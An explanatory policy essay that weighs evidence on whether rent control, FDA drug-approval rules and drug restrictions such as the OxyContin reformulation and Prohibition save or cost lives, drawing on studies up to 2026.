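Kholodilin lists the fall in moving as a harm because it can keep people from taking better jobs or finding more suitable homes. Tenants who want to stay would call it the purpose of the law. In San Francisco, rent control kept only a few tenants in their homes, but most of them would otherwise have left the city, so the tenants have the better argument there. The evidence on new construction is more mixed than the evidence on moving, probably in part because many laws exempt new buildings.

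### St Paul and the exemption for new buildings

In November 2021, voters in St Paul, Minnesota, approved a 3% cap on annual rent increases. The cap covered new buildings as well as old ones, and it still applied when a new tenant moved in. San Francisco's rules were looser on both points.

*The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control* (Ahern and Giacoletti) reports that property values fell by 4.4% to 5.8%. Renters gained overall and landlords lost, but richer renters gained more than poorer ones, and small landlords lost as much as large ones. Owner-occupiers also lost. An earlier version of the study, *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?* (2022), attributed a third of the fall in values to the effect of controlled buildings on the properties around them. However, prices right after a vote reflect buyers' expectations, and buyers may have expected the law to last in its original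 form.

In September 2022, St. Paul's city council exempted new buildings from rent control for 20 years, and in 2025 it permanently exempted everything built after 2004. The council wanted developers to start building again, but it is hard to tell how much the original law had deterred them. Reason (2022), a libertarian magazine critical of rent control, reports that Ahern and Giacoletti found only a small fall in building permits, which could have been due to chance.

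MassLandlords' *St Paul, Minn., Tried Rent Control; Here’s What Happened* reports that permits for apartment buildings later fell to a similar level in neighboring Minneapolis, which has no rent control. The landlords' association suggests that developers feared Minneapolis would adopt it too, since voters there had given the council permission to do so. Higher interest rates, which made building more expensive in both cities from 2022, could also explain the drop.

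Exempting new buildings is still sensible, because it takes nothing from existing tenants and lets developers charge enough to make building worthwhile. But it also gives owners of old buildings a reason to demolish them, as some did in San Francisco. Developers also have to believe that the exemption will last. San Francisco voters removed the city's exemption for small buildings after only 15 years. California now forbids cities to control rents in newer buildings, which gives developers more reason to trust the exemption.

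Who gains and who pays also depends on whether the rent can rise between tenants. A 2026 proposal in Massachusetts would have capped annual increases at inflation or 5%, whichever was lower, and kept the cap when a tenant left (Smith 2026, *Mass. Supreme Judicial Court strikes rent control question on the ballot*). Under that rule an owner has little to gain by pushing a tenant out, and a newcomer who finds a controlled apartment benefits too. But the rent might never catch up with the market, so the owner's reason to sell keeps growing. A spokesperson for Governor Maura Healey said the governor feared the measure would slow construction but supported a compromise.

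In June the state's highest court removed the proposal from the November ballot because it exempted housing run for religious purposes, and the state constitution doesn't allow such petitions to involve religion (Dorchester Reporter, *SJC knocks rent control off ballot in November, citing religious element*, 2026).

### The case for rent control

Tenants can't buy insurance against a rent increase. Someone who has lived in a neighbourhood for 20 years may have friends, a job and a child's school nearby, and would lose much more than moving expenses by leaving. Diamond and colleagues accept this argument, and their results support it. Tenants covered by rent control stayed longer, and those who gained the most security were often those who had been there longest.

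Landlords also have an advantage over current tenants. If moving would cost a tenant $3,000, the landlord can charge up to $250 a month more than the rent for a similar apartment, and the tenant would save nothing in the first year by moving. A cap can prevent this without pushing the rent below the market level. A moderate cap that exempts new buildings might therefore protect tenants from sudden increases while giving owners little reason to stop renting out their apartments.

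Developers disagree about how much a moderate rent cap would deter them. In a 2022 survey by two industry groups, 87.5% of apartment developers said they avoided places with rent control, but the groups oppose rent control and the developers had an interest in saying so. Bob Faith, the head of the large apartment company Greystar, has said an investment can succeed without a year of 14% rent increases.

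New York went further than a moderate cap in June 2026, when its Rent Guidelines Board voted seven to one to freeze rents, including those on two-year leases for the first time (Burke, 2026, *It's official*). The freeze covers about a million apartments, home to around two million people (ABC News, 2026, *Rent board fulfills Mamdani's vow to freeze the rent*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had promised the freeze, called it the relief that working people deserve. Landlords warned of decaying buildings and bankruptcies. Their worry is reasonable, especially if the city repeats the freeze, because if prices rise by 3% in a year, a frozen rent falls by about 3% in real terms while repairs get more expensive. It is too early to see the effects.

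The New York system also has no income limit. Mamdani lived in one of these apartments while earning nearly $150,000 a year as a state legislator. Rent control is an imprecise way to help poor tenants, because it helps whoever has the apartment, whatever their income.

Diamond and colleagues suggest that governments could insure tenants against large rent increases and pay for it with taxes, which would spread the cost more widely. Owners would still get the market rent and would have no new reason to sell. But giving tenants money can push up rents too. In a review of more than 700 studies, Kholodilin concluded that housing vouchers, which help tenants pay their rent, had raised rents overall.

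### Evictions and deaths

Rent control could save lives by preventing evictions and leaving tenants with more money for food and medicine. Graetz and colleagues (2024) found that American renters who faced eviction or spent a larger share of their income on rent were more likely to die in the following years. Illness and job loss can cause both eviction and early death, so preventing an eviction would not always prevent a death.

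Kholodilin's review found that tenants in controlled homes were less likely to be evicted than neighbours paying market rents. But controlled tenants may be more likely to be evicted when owners are trying to replace them, as in the parts of San Francisco where housing costs rose fastest.

Tenants whose rents aren't capped could also suffer. A household that spends 30% of its income on rent would spend about 31.5% after a 5.1% rise. That is a small change for one household, but many would face it, and some would already be close to losing their homes. Poorly maintained housing can also make people ill. Nobody has added up these effects, so there is no estimate of how many lives rent control saves or loses on net, and even the direction of the effect is unclear.

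## Does holding back new medicines until they are tested save patients?

Unlike rent control, testing medicines clearly affects how many people die, and it can both prevent and cause deaths. Modern testing rules were strongly influenced by thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave pregnant women for morning sickness around 1960. Thousands of the women had babies with missing or shortened limbs. Few were American, because companies already had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing thalidomide, kept asking for better evidence.

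Congress tightened the law anyway, passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a new drug works as well as that it is safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been attacking the industry over its prices, advertising and the weak evidence for many of its products, but his bill would probably have failed without thalidomide. Thalidomide is good evidence that checking a drug's safety prevents harm, but much weaker evidence for making patients wait, often for years, until a company has proved that a safe drug also works.

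### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug (a Type I error) or by delaying or refusing a good one (a Type II error). With a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it usually takes longer, and it puts more volunteers on whichever treatment turns out to be worse.

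Deaths from delaying a good drug are harder to trace than deaths from a harmful one. When someone dies of liver failure after taking a new diabetes drug, there is a medical record and a family who can sue. But after a good heart drug goes on sale, nobody can tell which of the patients who died the year before would have survived with it, since no drug works for everyone.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers write about the people a bad drug killed, while those who died waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". This is a believable account of what officials fear, though drug companies and patient groups also press them to move faster. It doesn't establish how many people died waiting.

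### The fall in new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to find out in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose formula nobody had sold before. American companies introduced about 44 a year from 1959 to 1962, but only 17 a year from 1963 to 1966 and 15 a year from 1967 to 1970. He also concluded that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he put the net cost of the extra sickness and death at $300 to $400 million a year.

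The fall in the number of new drugs doesn't by itself show that patients lost anything, because the missing drugs might have been the useless ones that Congress wanted to stop. Peltzman judged the drugs by how much of each one people were willing to buy once they had some experience with it. That is reasonable for a headache pill, since patients can tell whether the headache has gone, but the method is weakest for the drugs that matter most for preventing deaths. If a heart drug cuts the risk of dying this year from 10% to 8%, a doctor couldn't notice the benefit from treating a few dozen patients.

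He also had to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries by 1962, and thalidomide might have made companies more careful whatever Congress did. Economists tried to separate these effects from the law's by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser for most of the 1960s. Companies got fewer new drugs for their research money over time in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. The law probably caused only part of the American decline.

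By the mid-1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than Europeans did, or never got them. According to a Cato Institute article, the time needed to develop a drug had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. The cost had reached about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the early-1960s figure. Peltzman blamed the 1962 law only for a doubling of costs, so much of that increase probably had other causes, including inflation.

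Delaying a drug harms patients only if the drug is good. British doctors could prescribe practolol, a heart drug the FDA never approved, until they found that it damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Practolol was a beta blocker, and other beta blockers turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks. Americans waited longer than the British for several of those too. The same caution protected Americans from practolol and delayed similar drugs that would have saved lives, so counting the years of delay can't show which effect was larger.

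### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for those with priority. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

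*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) weighed what patients gained from those months against the harm from unsafe drugs. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure is based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The paper calls it an extreme upper bound, and a slower review might well have missed some of the same dangers.

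The gain from faster review is an estimate of what earlier sales were worth to patients and companies, converted into years of life, rather than a count of patients. Philipson and Sun put that value at $18 billion to $31 billion, which equals the reported 180,000 to 310,000 life-years if each is worth $100,000. If each is worth $200,000, the gain falls to between 90,000 and 155,000 life-years. The published version also lowered the bottom of the dollar range to $14 billion, or 70,000 life-years at $200,000 each. The gain would still exceed the 56,000 life-years lost, but by only 14,000 at the low end.

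The figure for harm may also be too low. If the people who died had ten years left on average, 5,600 deaths would account for all 56,000 life-years. Millions of Americans took Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Later research on Vioxx patients argues that Philipson and colleagues seriously underestimated the damage. But the clearest evidence against Vioxx came from a trial that ended years after its approval, so a few more months of review might only have postponed the deaths.

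In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for harm from the deadlines among drugs approved since 1993. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the 216 others (six or seven). That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The near-deadline drugs with safety problems included Vioxx and Rezulin, a diabetes drug that damaged some patients' livers.

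The drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, because difficult applications take longer to review. But the most difficult applications should have missed the deadline, and the drugs approved after it had fewer problems. That makes it more likely that some reviewers ran out of time and approved drugs they still had doubts about. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA disagreed and prepared a rebuttal.

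Both studies could be right. Carpenter and his colleagues counted drugs, not patients, and a few additional dangerous drugs could take fewer years of life than the other drugs saved by arriving early. They suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines, which would keep most of the gain in review speed. A reviewer who spends an extra month on a worrying liver test might save lives, but no one is protected while an application sits unread for a year. The value of any other waiting period, including those proposed for AI models, also depends on what people learn during it.

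### How sure should a regulator be?

A company normally has to show that its trial would have had at most a 2.5% chance of making the drug look effective if the drug did nothing. The company also makes the trial large enough to give an effective drug roughly an 80% chance of passing. These conventions are the same for a fatal cancer as for a mild rash, and they came partly from manufacturing, where a wrong decision means throwing away a good batch of products.

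Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked out what the limit should be for different diseases. They looked for the trial that would do the least expected harm:

*Expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance it fails × harm of rejecting it)*

They assumed that a useless drug also has side effects, and counted the harm to volunteers who get the worse treatment during the trial. Harm here means damage to health, not financial loss.

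An invented example shows why the disease matters. Suppose companies test 100 drugs in trials of a fixed size, and 50 of the drugs work and 50 are useless. The last two columns give total harm, counting each less serious error as 1 and each more serious error as 10.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Harm if rejecting a good drug is 10 times worse | Harm if approving a useless drug is 10 times worse |
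|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 10 | 101.25 | 22.5 |
| 8% | 4 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
| 20% | 10 | 1.25 | 22.5 | 101.25 |

If a disease kills nearly everyone who has it, patients lose little by trying a useless drug and a lot by missing a good one, so the loosest approval standard does the least harm. The strictest standard is best for diseases that people live with for decades, because side effects matter more.

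In their working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on 25 of the deadliest diseases to estimate the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, where only 1% of patients with the most advanced form survived five years, the best limit was 27.9%, about 11 times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2%, about half the usual one. Cirrhosis of the liver (16.6%) and heart disease caused by high blood pressure (8.1%) fell in between. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that calling the FDA too cautious or too lax without saying for which disease is "uninformed and vacuous".

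They are right that a single standard makes little sense, but if most of the drugs in trials don't work, a limit as loose as 27.9% could mean that most approved drugs don't work either. Suppose only 10 of 100 new drugs for pancreatic cancer are effective. About 25 of the 90 useless ones would pass, outnumbering the effective ones. Patients this ill may have time to try only one or two drugs. A looser standard would also encourage companies to test weaker candidates. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, warns that when there is little prior reason to think a drug works, even the 2.5% limit may let through too many useless ones.

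### Accelerated approval

AIDS patients made much the same argument long before anyone calculated these limits. In the 1980s most people who developed AIDS died within a few years, and no treatment was approved until 1987. Activists argued that dying people should be free to take risks that would be foolish for anyone else, and in October 1988 hundreds of them surrounded the FDA's headquarters. In rules adopted that year, the agency told its staff to be more flexible about drugs for life-threatening diseases.

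The FDA went further in 1992 with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict whether patients will benefit. For HIV, this could be the number of immune cells in a patient's blood. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that the company then runs a confirmatory trial to check that patients do benefit. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Patients get the drug years earlier, but some take drugs that turn out not to work.

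The exchange was clearly worthwhile for HIV. Several of the drugs in the combination treatments of the mid-1990s came through this route, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell sharply soon afterwards. Immune cell recovery was a good surrogate because people who had it did live longer.

Other surrogates have been less reliable. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births. In a larger trial reported in 2019, it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end a drug's sales, and patients who can already get the drug are reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and by speeding up withdrawal.

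These safeguards apply only to drugs that use the accelerated route. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes a 2026 study of American approvals for adult cancers over two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Regular approval is not normally conditional on a later trial to confirm that patients benefit, so in those cases the FDA accepted the weaker evidence without the promise of a follow-up trial that is supposed to come with it.

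### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials, though since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the default (The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026)). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* estimates that a second trial typically costs $50 million to $500 million and adds two to four years.

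If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, requiring a second trial cuts its chance of getting through from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 1,600. But the second trial also cuts the chance for a good drug, from 80% to 64% if it has an 80% chance of passing each one. In the invented example with 50 good drugs and 50 useless ones, dropping the second trial would let through about one more useless drug and eight more good ones, which would also arrive years sooner. The supporting evidence should also stop some of the useless drugs.

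For deadly diseases this looks like a good trade. But the FDA was already accepting single trials for many cancers and rare diseases. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often supported by a single study. The new default should therefore make the most difference for common, less deadly diseases, where the case for taking more risk is weaker.

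The FDA's draft guide, published in June, deals with some of this. The agency expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. It can still ask for a second trial, for instance when the first left out some of the age groups that will take the drug. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are "exceptionally compelling". In September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

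The FDA has loosened its rules most for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for an ordinary trial. In September 2025 it introduced a process for very small groups of patients with a known genetic defect, and in February 2026 it proposed guidance for treatments designed for individual patients. In October it announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases (Jensen 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

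A 2025 case shows the risk of requiring less new evidence. That June, the FDA allowed Sarepta, a gene therapy company, to reuse evidence about the virus that delivers its treatments when applying for approval of new treatments. Weeks later the agency withdrew this permission, citing three patient deaths linked to the technology (BioSpace).

Some of the other changes save time without weakening the final test of whether a drug works. Companies often submit more manufacturing data than they need to before first trying a drug in people. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA says that submitting only the necessary data can save 6 to 12 months. If that is right, patients with any disease could benefit.

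It is unclear how long the new one-trial default will last. A future commissioner could reverse the policy, and Makary and Prasad have both left their posts. In November 2026 the FDA shelved a controversial voucher programme for priority drugs, which was also meant to speed things up (RAPS's *This Week*).

### What doctors learn from a trial

Doctors learn much of what they need to know about a medicine from trials, including the right dose, which patients benefit and what side effects to look for. Yet most estimates of the harm from delay treat a medicine as equally useful whether or not anyone has tested it. The FDA's draft guide gives the example of a new diabetes drug. One trial might test it in people who are only dieting and exercising, and another in people already taking two or three other drugs. The second trial makes a false result less likely, and doctors also learn from it whether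 the drug helps patients who are already on treatment.

Companies would run fewer of these trials if the law didn't require them, because trials are expensive, the results also help competitors, and they might show that a profitable product is useless. Makena shows how difficult it is to find out whether a drug works once it is on sale. This is the best reason for requiring trials before sale, and it applies even to drugs that turn out to be good.

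Testing may also make people more willing to use new medicines. Patients can't check a drug for themselves, and many would refuse one if they thought nobody else had either. Gibson Dunn warns that insurers may be reluctant to pay for drugs approved on a single trial, in which case faster approval would not always mean faster treatment. The argument is plausible, but lost trust is much harder to measure than a two-year delay.

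The Covid-19 vaccines are the best recent example of speed saving lives. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, concludes that their accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The companies still tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers, at least half of whom got the vaccine. They saved time by overlapping stages that normally run in sequence and by manufacturing doses before they knew the results. The trials also produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug for a slower disease can take years to show whether fewer patients die, however quickly the regulator reviews the results.

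## What happens when a rule restricts a drug people still want?

A patient who can't get an untested medicine usually has to go without, but someone addicted to a drug has a much stronger reason to find a replacement, which may be more dangerous. This happened in the United States after the painkiller OxyContin became harder to misuse in 2010. But banning alcohol in the 1920s probably saved lives, and a shortage of illegal fentanyl may now be saving thousands of Americans a year.

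### Why the replacement is often stronger

A smuggler's risk of getting caught depends more on the bulk of the goods than on the number of doses, so restriction favours compact, potent drugs. Fentanyl, a synthetic drug in the same family as morphine and heroin (the opioids), is about 50 times stronger than heroin, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018). One kilogram of fentanyl can therefore replace about 50 kilograms of heroin. Drug policy writers call this shift towards stronger drugs the potency effect, or the "iron law of prohibition".

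Restriction can also push buyers toward stronger drugs. Suppose a weak drug costs $10 and a strong one $20, and a ban adds $10 to the price of each to cover the seller's risk. The strong drug then costs one and a half times as much as the weak one, instead of twice as much. Dosing errors are more dangerous with strong drugs, and illegal drugs come without a reliable label.

Restriction can still work, because higher prices and more trouble getting the drug lead some people to quit and others never to start. Whether deaths rise depends on how many people switch to a substitute and how much deadlier it is. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Suppose a rule stops 100,000 people from misusing painkillers, 150 of whom would otherwise have died of an overdose within a year.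 The last column assumes, for illustration, that dealers' additives have made heroin three times as deadly.

| Share who switch to heroin | Net lives saved per year, ordinary heroin | Net lives saved per year, deadlier heroin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | −300 |
| 50% | −100 | −600 |

The rule saves lives if fewer than 30% of these people switch to ordinary heroin, or fewer than 10% if the heroin is the deadlier kind. The same rule could therefore save lives at first and cause more deaths than it prevents a few years later, even if nobody else switched. The real balance is probably worse than the table shows, because the heaviest users are the most likely to switch and to overdose. The balance would be better if the rule also kept many people from starting. A similar calculation would apply to limits on AI if users could move to foreign models or to open-weight ones, which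 anyone can download.

### OxyContin after 2010

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, so each pill contains a large dose. Users found they could crush the pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the FDA approved a version that turned gummy when crushed, and that August the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the old pill with it. No law banned the old pill, but Purdue stopped shipping it anywhere in the country, which had much the same effect as a ban. Patients who swallowed the new pills as prescribed still got pain relief.

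The new pill reduced misuse, as Purdue had intended. The share of people who told a national survey that they had misused OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little in the previous decade.

State rules on prescribing and other things were changing too, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the new pill was responsible. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been from 2004 to 2009. The rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

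Before 2010, heroin deaths were unrelated to a state's rate of OxyContin misuse. The year after the pill changed, they began rising faster in states where misuse had been more common, and the gap kept growing. Painkiller misuse in general did not predict the rise, so broader opioid policies are an unlikely cause. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly one extra death a year for every 300 people who stopped misusing the pill. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, though their estimates for opioids other than heroin are imprecise.

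Evans and colleagues looked at the timing instead. In monthly figures, oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Use of the seven other opioids that federal officials track did not turn downwards at that point, so a general crackdown is unlikely to explain the change. Florida shut down many clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone, but most of the important measures came in the second half of 2011. Heroin deaths also rose about three and a half times in states with little connection to those clinics.

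Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, but their evidence shows only that they couldn't detect a change in the national total of heroin and opioid deaths combined. The effect probably varied by place. Combined deaths grew more slowly after the change where people used a lot of oxycodone and heroin was scarce, but not where both were common. Evans and colleagues compare the result to Peltzman's claim about seat belts. The evidence that people's responses cancelled the benefit is much better for the pill than for seat belts, though this depended on a substitute being easy to find.

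Restricting one painkiller at a time let people switch to another before moving to heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) tracked Opana ER, a similar prescription painkiller that users could still crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after the OxyContin change, offsetting about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. When its maker introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, the states that had used the most Opana ER saw a further move to heroin. The paper estimates that heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016 if Opana ER had not been available as a substitute.

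### The longer run

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states to 2017 and found that the new pill led to more deaths later. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Cocaine deaths then rose there too, mostly among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid. First-time admissions for heroin treatment also kept rising faster in these states, so there was no sign of the drop in new addictions that might have saved lives over time.

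They argue that OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that suppliers met the new demand with fentanyl because it was cheap and strong. They estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 figure equals about 38,000 deaths, more than half of all overdose deaths in the United States that year.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. To get a national figure, Powell and Pacula had to estimate what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin misuse, although no state was like that. Their method implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the new pill, and they admit that this may come from extrapolating too far from the data. Fentanyl also spread first in the eastern states, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that mixed easily with it. If OxyContin misuse was more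 common in those states, the estimated effect of the new pill would wrongly include some deaths caused by fentanyl's earlier arrival.

Some restriction of OxyContin may still have been justified. But by 2010 hundreds of thousands of people were misusing it every month, and the change took away their supply without offering anything safer. Graham and colleagues recommend controlling such drugs carefully before they become popular. Where many people already depend on one, they want governments to steer users towards the least harmful substitutes, such as methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction.

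### Alcohol in the 1920s

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, estimates consumption from deaths linked to alcohol, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its level before Prohibition, then recovered to 60–70% of that level within several years as illegal supply grew. Consumption barely changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its old level.

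The potency effect also appeared under Prohibition. A smuggler could earn far more from a truckload of spirits than from a truckload of beer, so beer drinking fell sharply while spirits held up much better. Americans still drank less alcohol overall throughout the 1920s, and this improved their health.

Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, were much lower in the 1920s than before the First World War. Much of the fall came before 1920, when many states already had their own bans and the war had restricted supply. Angela Dills and Miron estimated that national Prohibition itself reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%. At about seven cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people a year, that would mean roughly 900 to 2,000 fewer deaths a year, or about 12,500 to 28,000 over the nearly 14 years of Prohibition.

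Babies probably benefited as well, perhaps because fewer women drank while pregnant. The economists David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka compared counties that allowed alcohol after 1933 with those that stayed dry, and attributed more than 13,000 infant deaths between 1934 and 1939 to repeal. Some of these deaths were in dry counties where people could easily buy alcohol in a neighboring wet county. If Prohibition had prevented similar deaths while it lasted, the gain in life-years would have been very large, because each baby saved would have had a whole lifetime ahead.

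But drinkers also died from badly made spirits and from industrial alcohol, which the government required manufacturers to poison so that people wouldn't drink it. Bootleggers stole it and tried to remove the poison, but often failed. A common but very rough estimate is 10,000 deaths over the whole period.

Gangs also killed people in fights over the trade. The recorded homicide rate rose during Prohibition and fell after repeal. But the rate had already been rising before 1920, partly because states with higher homicide rates were joining the national death records, so this pattern is weaker evidence against the ban than it looks. The economist Emily Owens compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that the bans did not raise murder rates overall. A drop in drunken violence may have offset the gang killings.

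On these figures Prohibition probably saved lives on net. It differed from the OxyContin case in that most people who gave up beer did not switch to something several times more likely to kill them. That doesn't make it a good law, because millions of people lost something they enjoyed and the illegal trade corrupted police forces and city governments. But it is poor evidence for the claim that bans always kill more people than they save.

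### Oregon removes the penalties

If punishing drug users causes deaths, ending the punishment should prevent some of them. Oregon tried this in February 2021, when a ballot measure replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 fine that people could avoid by calling a health hotline. Selling drugs remained a crime, so users still bought from the same unregulated market, and their supply was no safer than before.

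Researchers disagreed about whether decriminalisation increased overdose deaths in Oregon. Noah Spencer compared the state with a weighted mix of other states and estimated 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues used a similar method and found no clear effect in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues then pointed out that fentanyl had taken over Oregon's drug supply at about the time the law changed. After adjusting for its spread, they no longer found a link between decriminalisation and deaths.

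Zoorob's explanation is the most convincing, because fentanyl had already caused steep rises in overdose deaths in eastern states that never decriminalised drugs. But his explanation doesn't show that decriminalisation saved lives. Money for treatment was slow to arrive, and few people who were fined sought help.

Oregon made drug possession a crime again in September 2024. AJMC's *Drug Overdoses Drop by 14% in 2025 Compared With Previous Year* (2026) lists Oregon among the states where overdose deaths fell by 28–35% in 2025. The same list includes New York, North Carolina and Alabama, which had not tried decriminalisation, so something other than Oregon's law was probably reducing deaths in all four states.

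### From fentanyl to nitazenes

For several years Chinese companies sold finished fentanyl to American buyers by post. When governments banned a particular version, chemists altered the molecule slightly to make one that was still legal. In May 2019 China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a group. Mexican traffickers increasingly bought the ingredients from China and made the fentanyl themselves, so the restriction largely moved production to Mexico.

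Nitazenes, another group of opioids, began to appear in drug supplies at about the same time. Swiss chemists had invented them in the 1950s, but no company ever sold them as medicines. Some are several times stronger than fentanyl, and laws that defined fentanyl by its chemical structure did not cover them. The timing suggests that the controls encouraged the switch, though sellers might have tried nitazenes anyway. The Cato Institute reports that nitazenes are turning up more often in toxicology tests. They still account for a small share of American overdose deaths, so they have not cancelled out the recent fall in deaths. They could become a serious problem if fentanyl stays scarce.

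### Why are overdose deaths falling?

American overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in the year to June 2023 to about 72,000 in the year to August 2025, according to Brookings. The decline has continued, with a 12% fall in the year to March 2026, although deaths rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that fentanyl became scarce, possibly because China tightened its controls on the ingredients. Petrova describes the evidence in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (2026). The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by police fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. The number of seizures in the second half of 2024 was 37% below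 its peak. In July 2023, Reddit users began to complain of a fentanyl "drought".

The comparison with Canada is the best part of the argument. Canadian traffickers mostly make their own fentanyl, while Americans get theirs from Mexico, but both supplies rely on Chinese ingredients. Opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, at nearly the same time as in the United States. A crackdown at the Mexican border or a war between cartels would not explain the decline in Canada.

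The link to the Chinese government is weaker. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November to cooperate on drugs. China had taken some steps earlier that year, but there is little public information about them. Fortune (2026) calls the paper "a bit speculative" and quotes co-author Peter Reuter as saying only that "we thought we could make a case".

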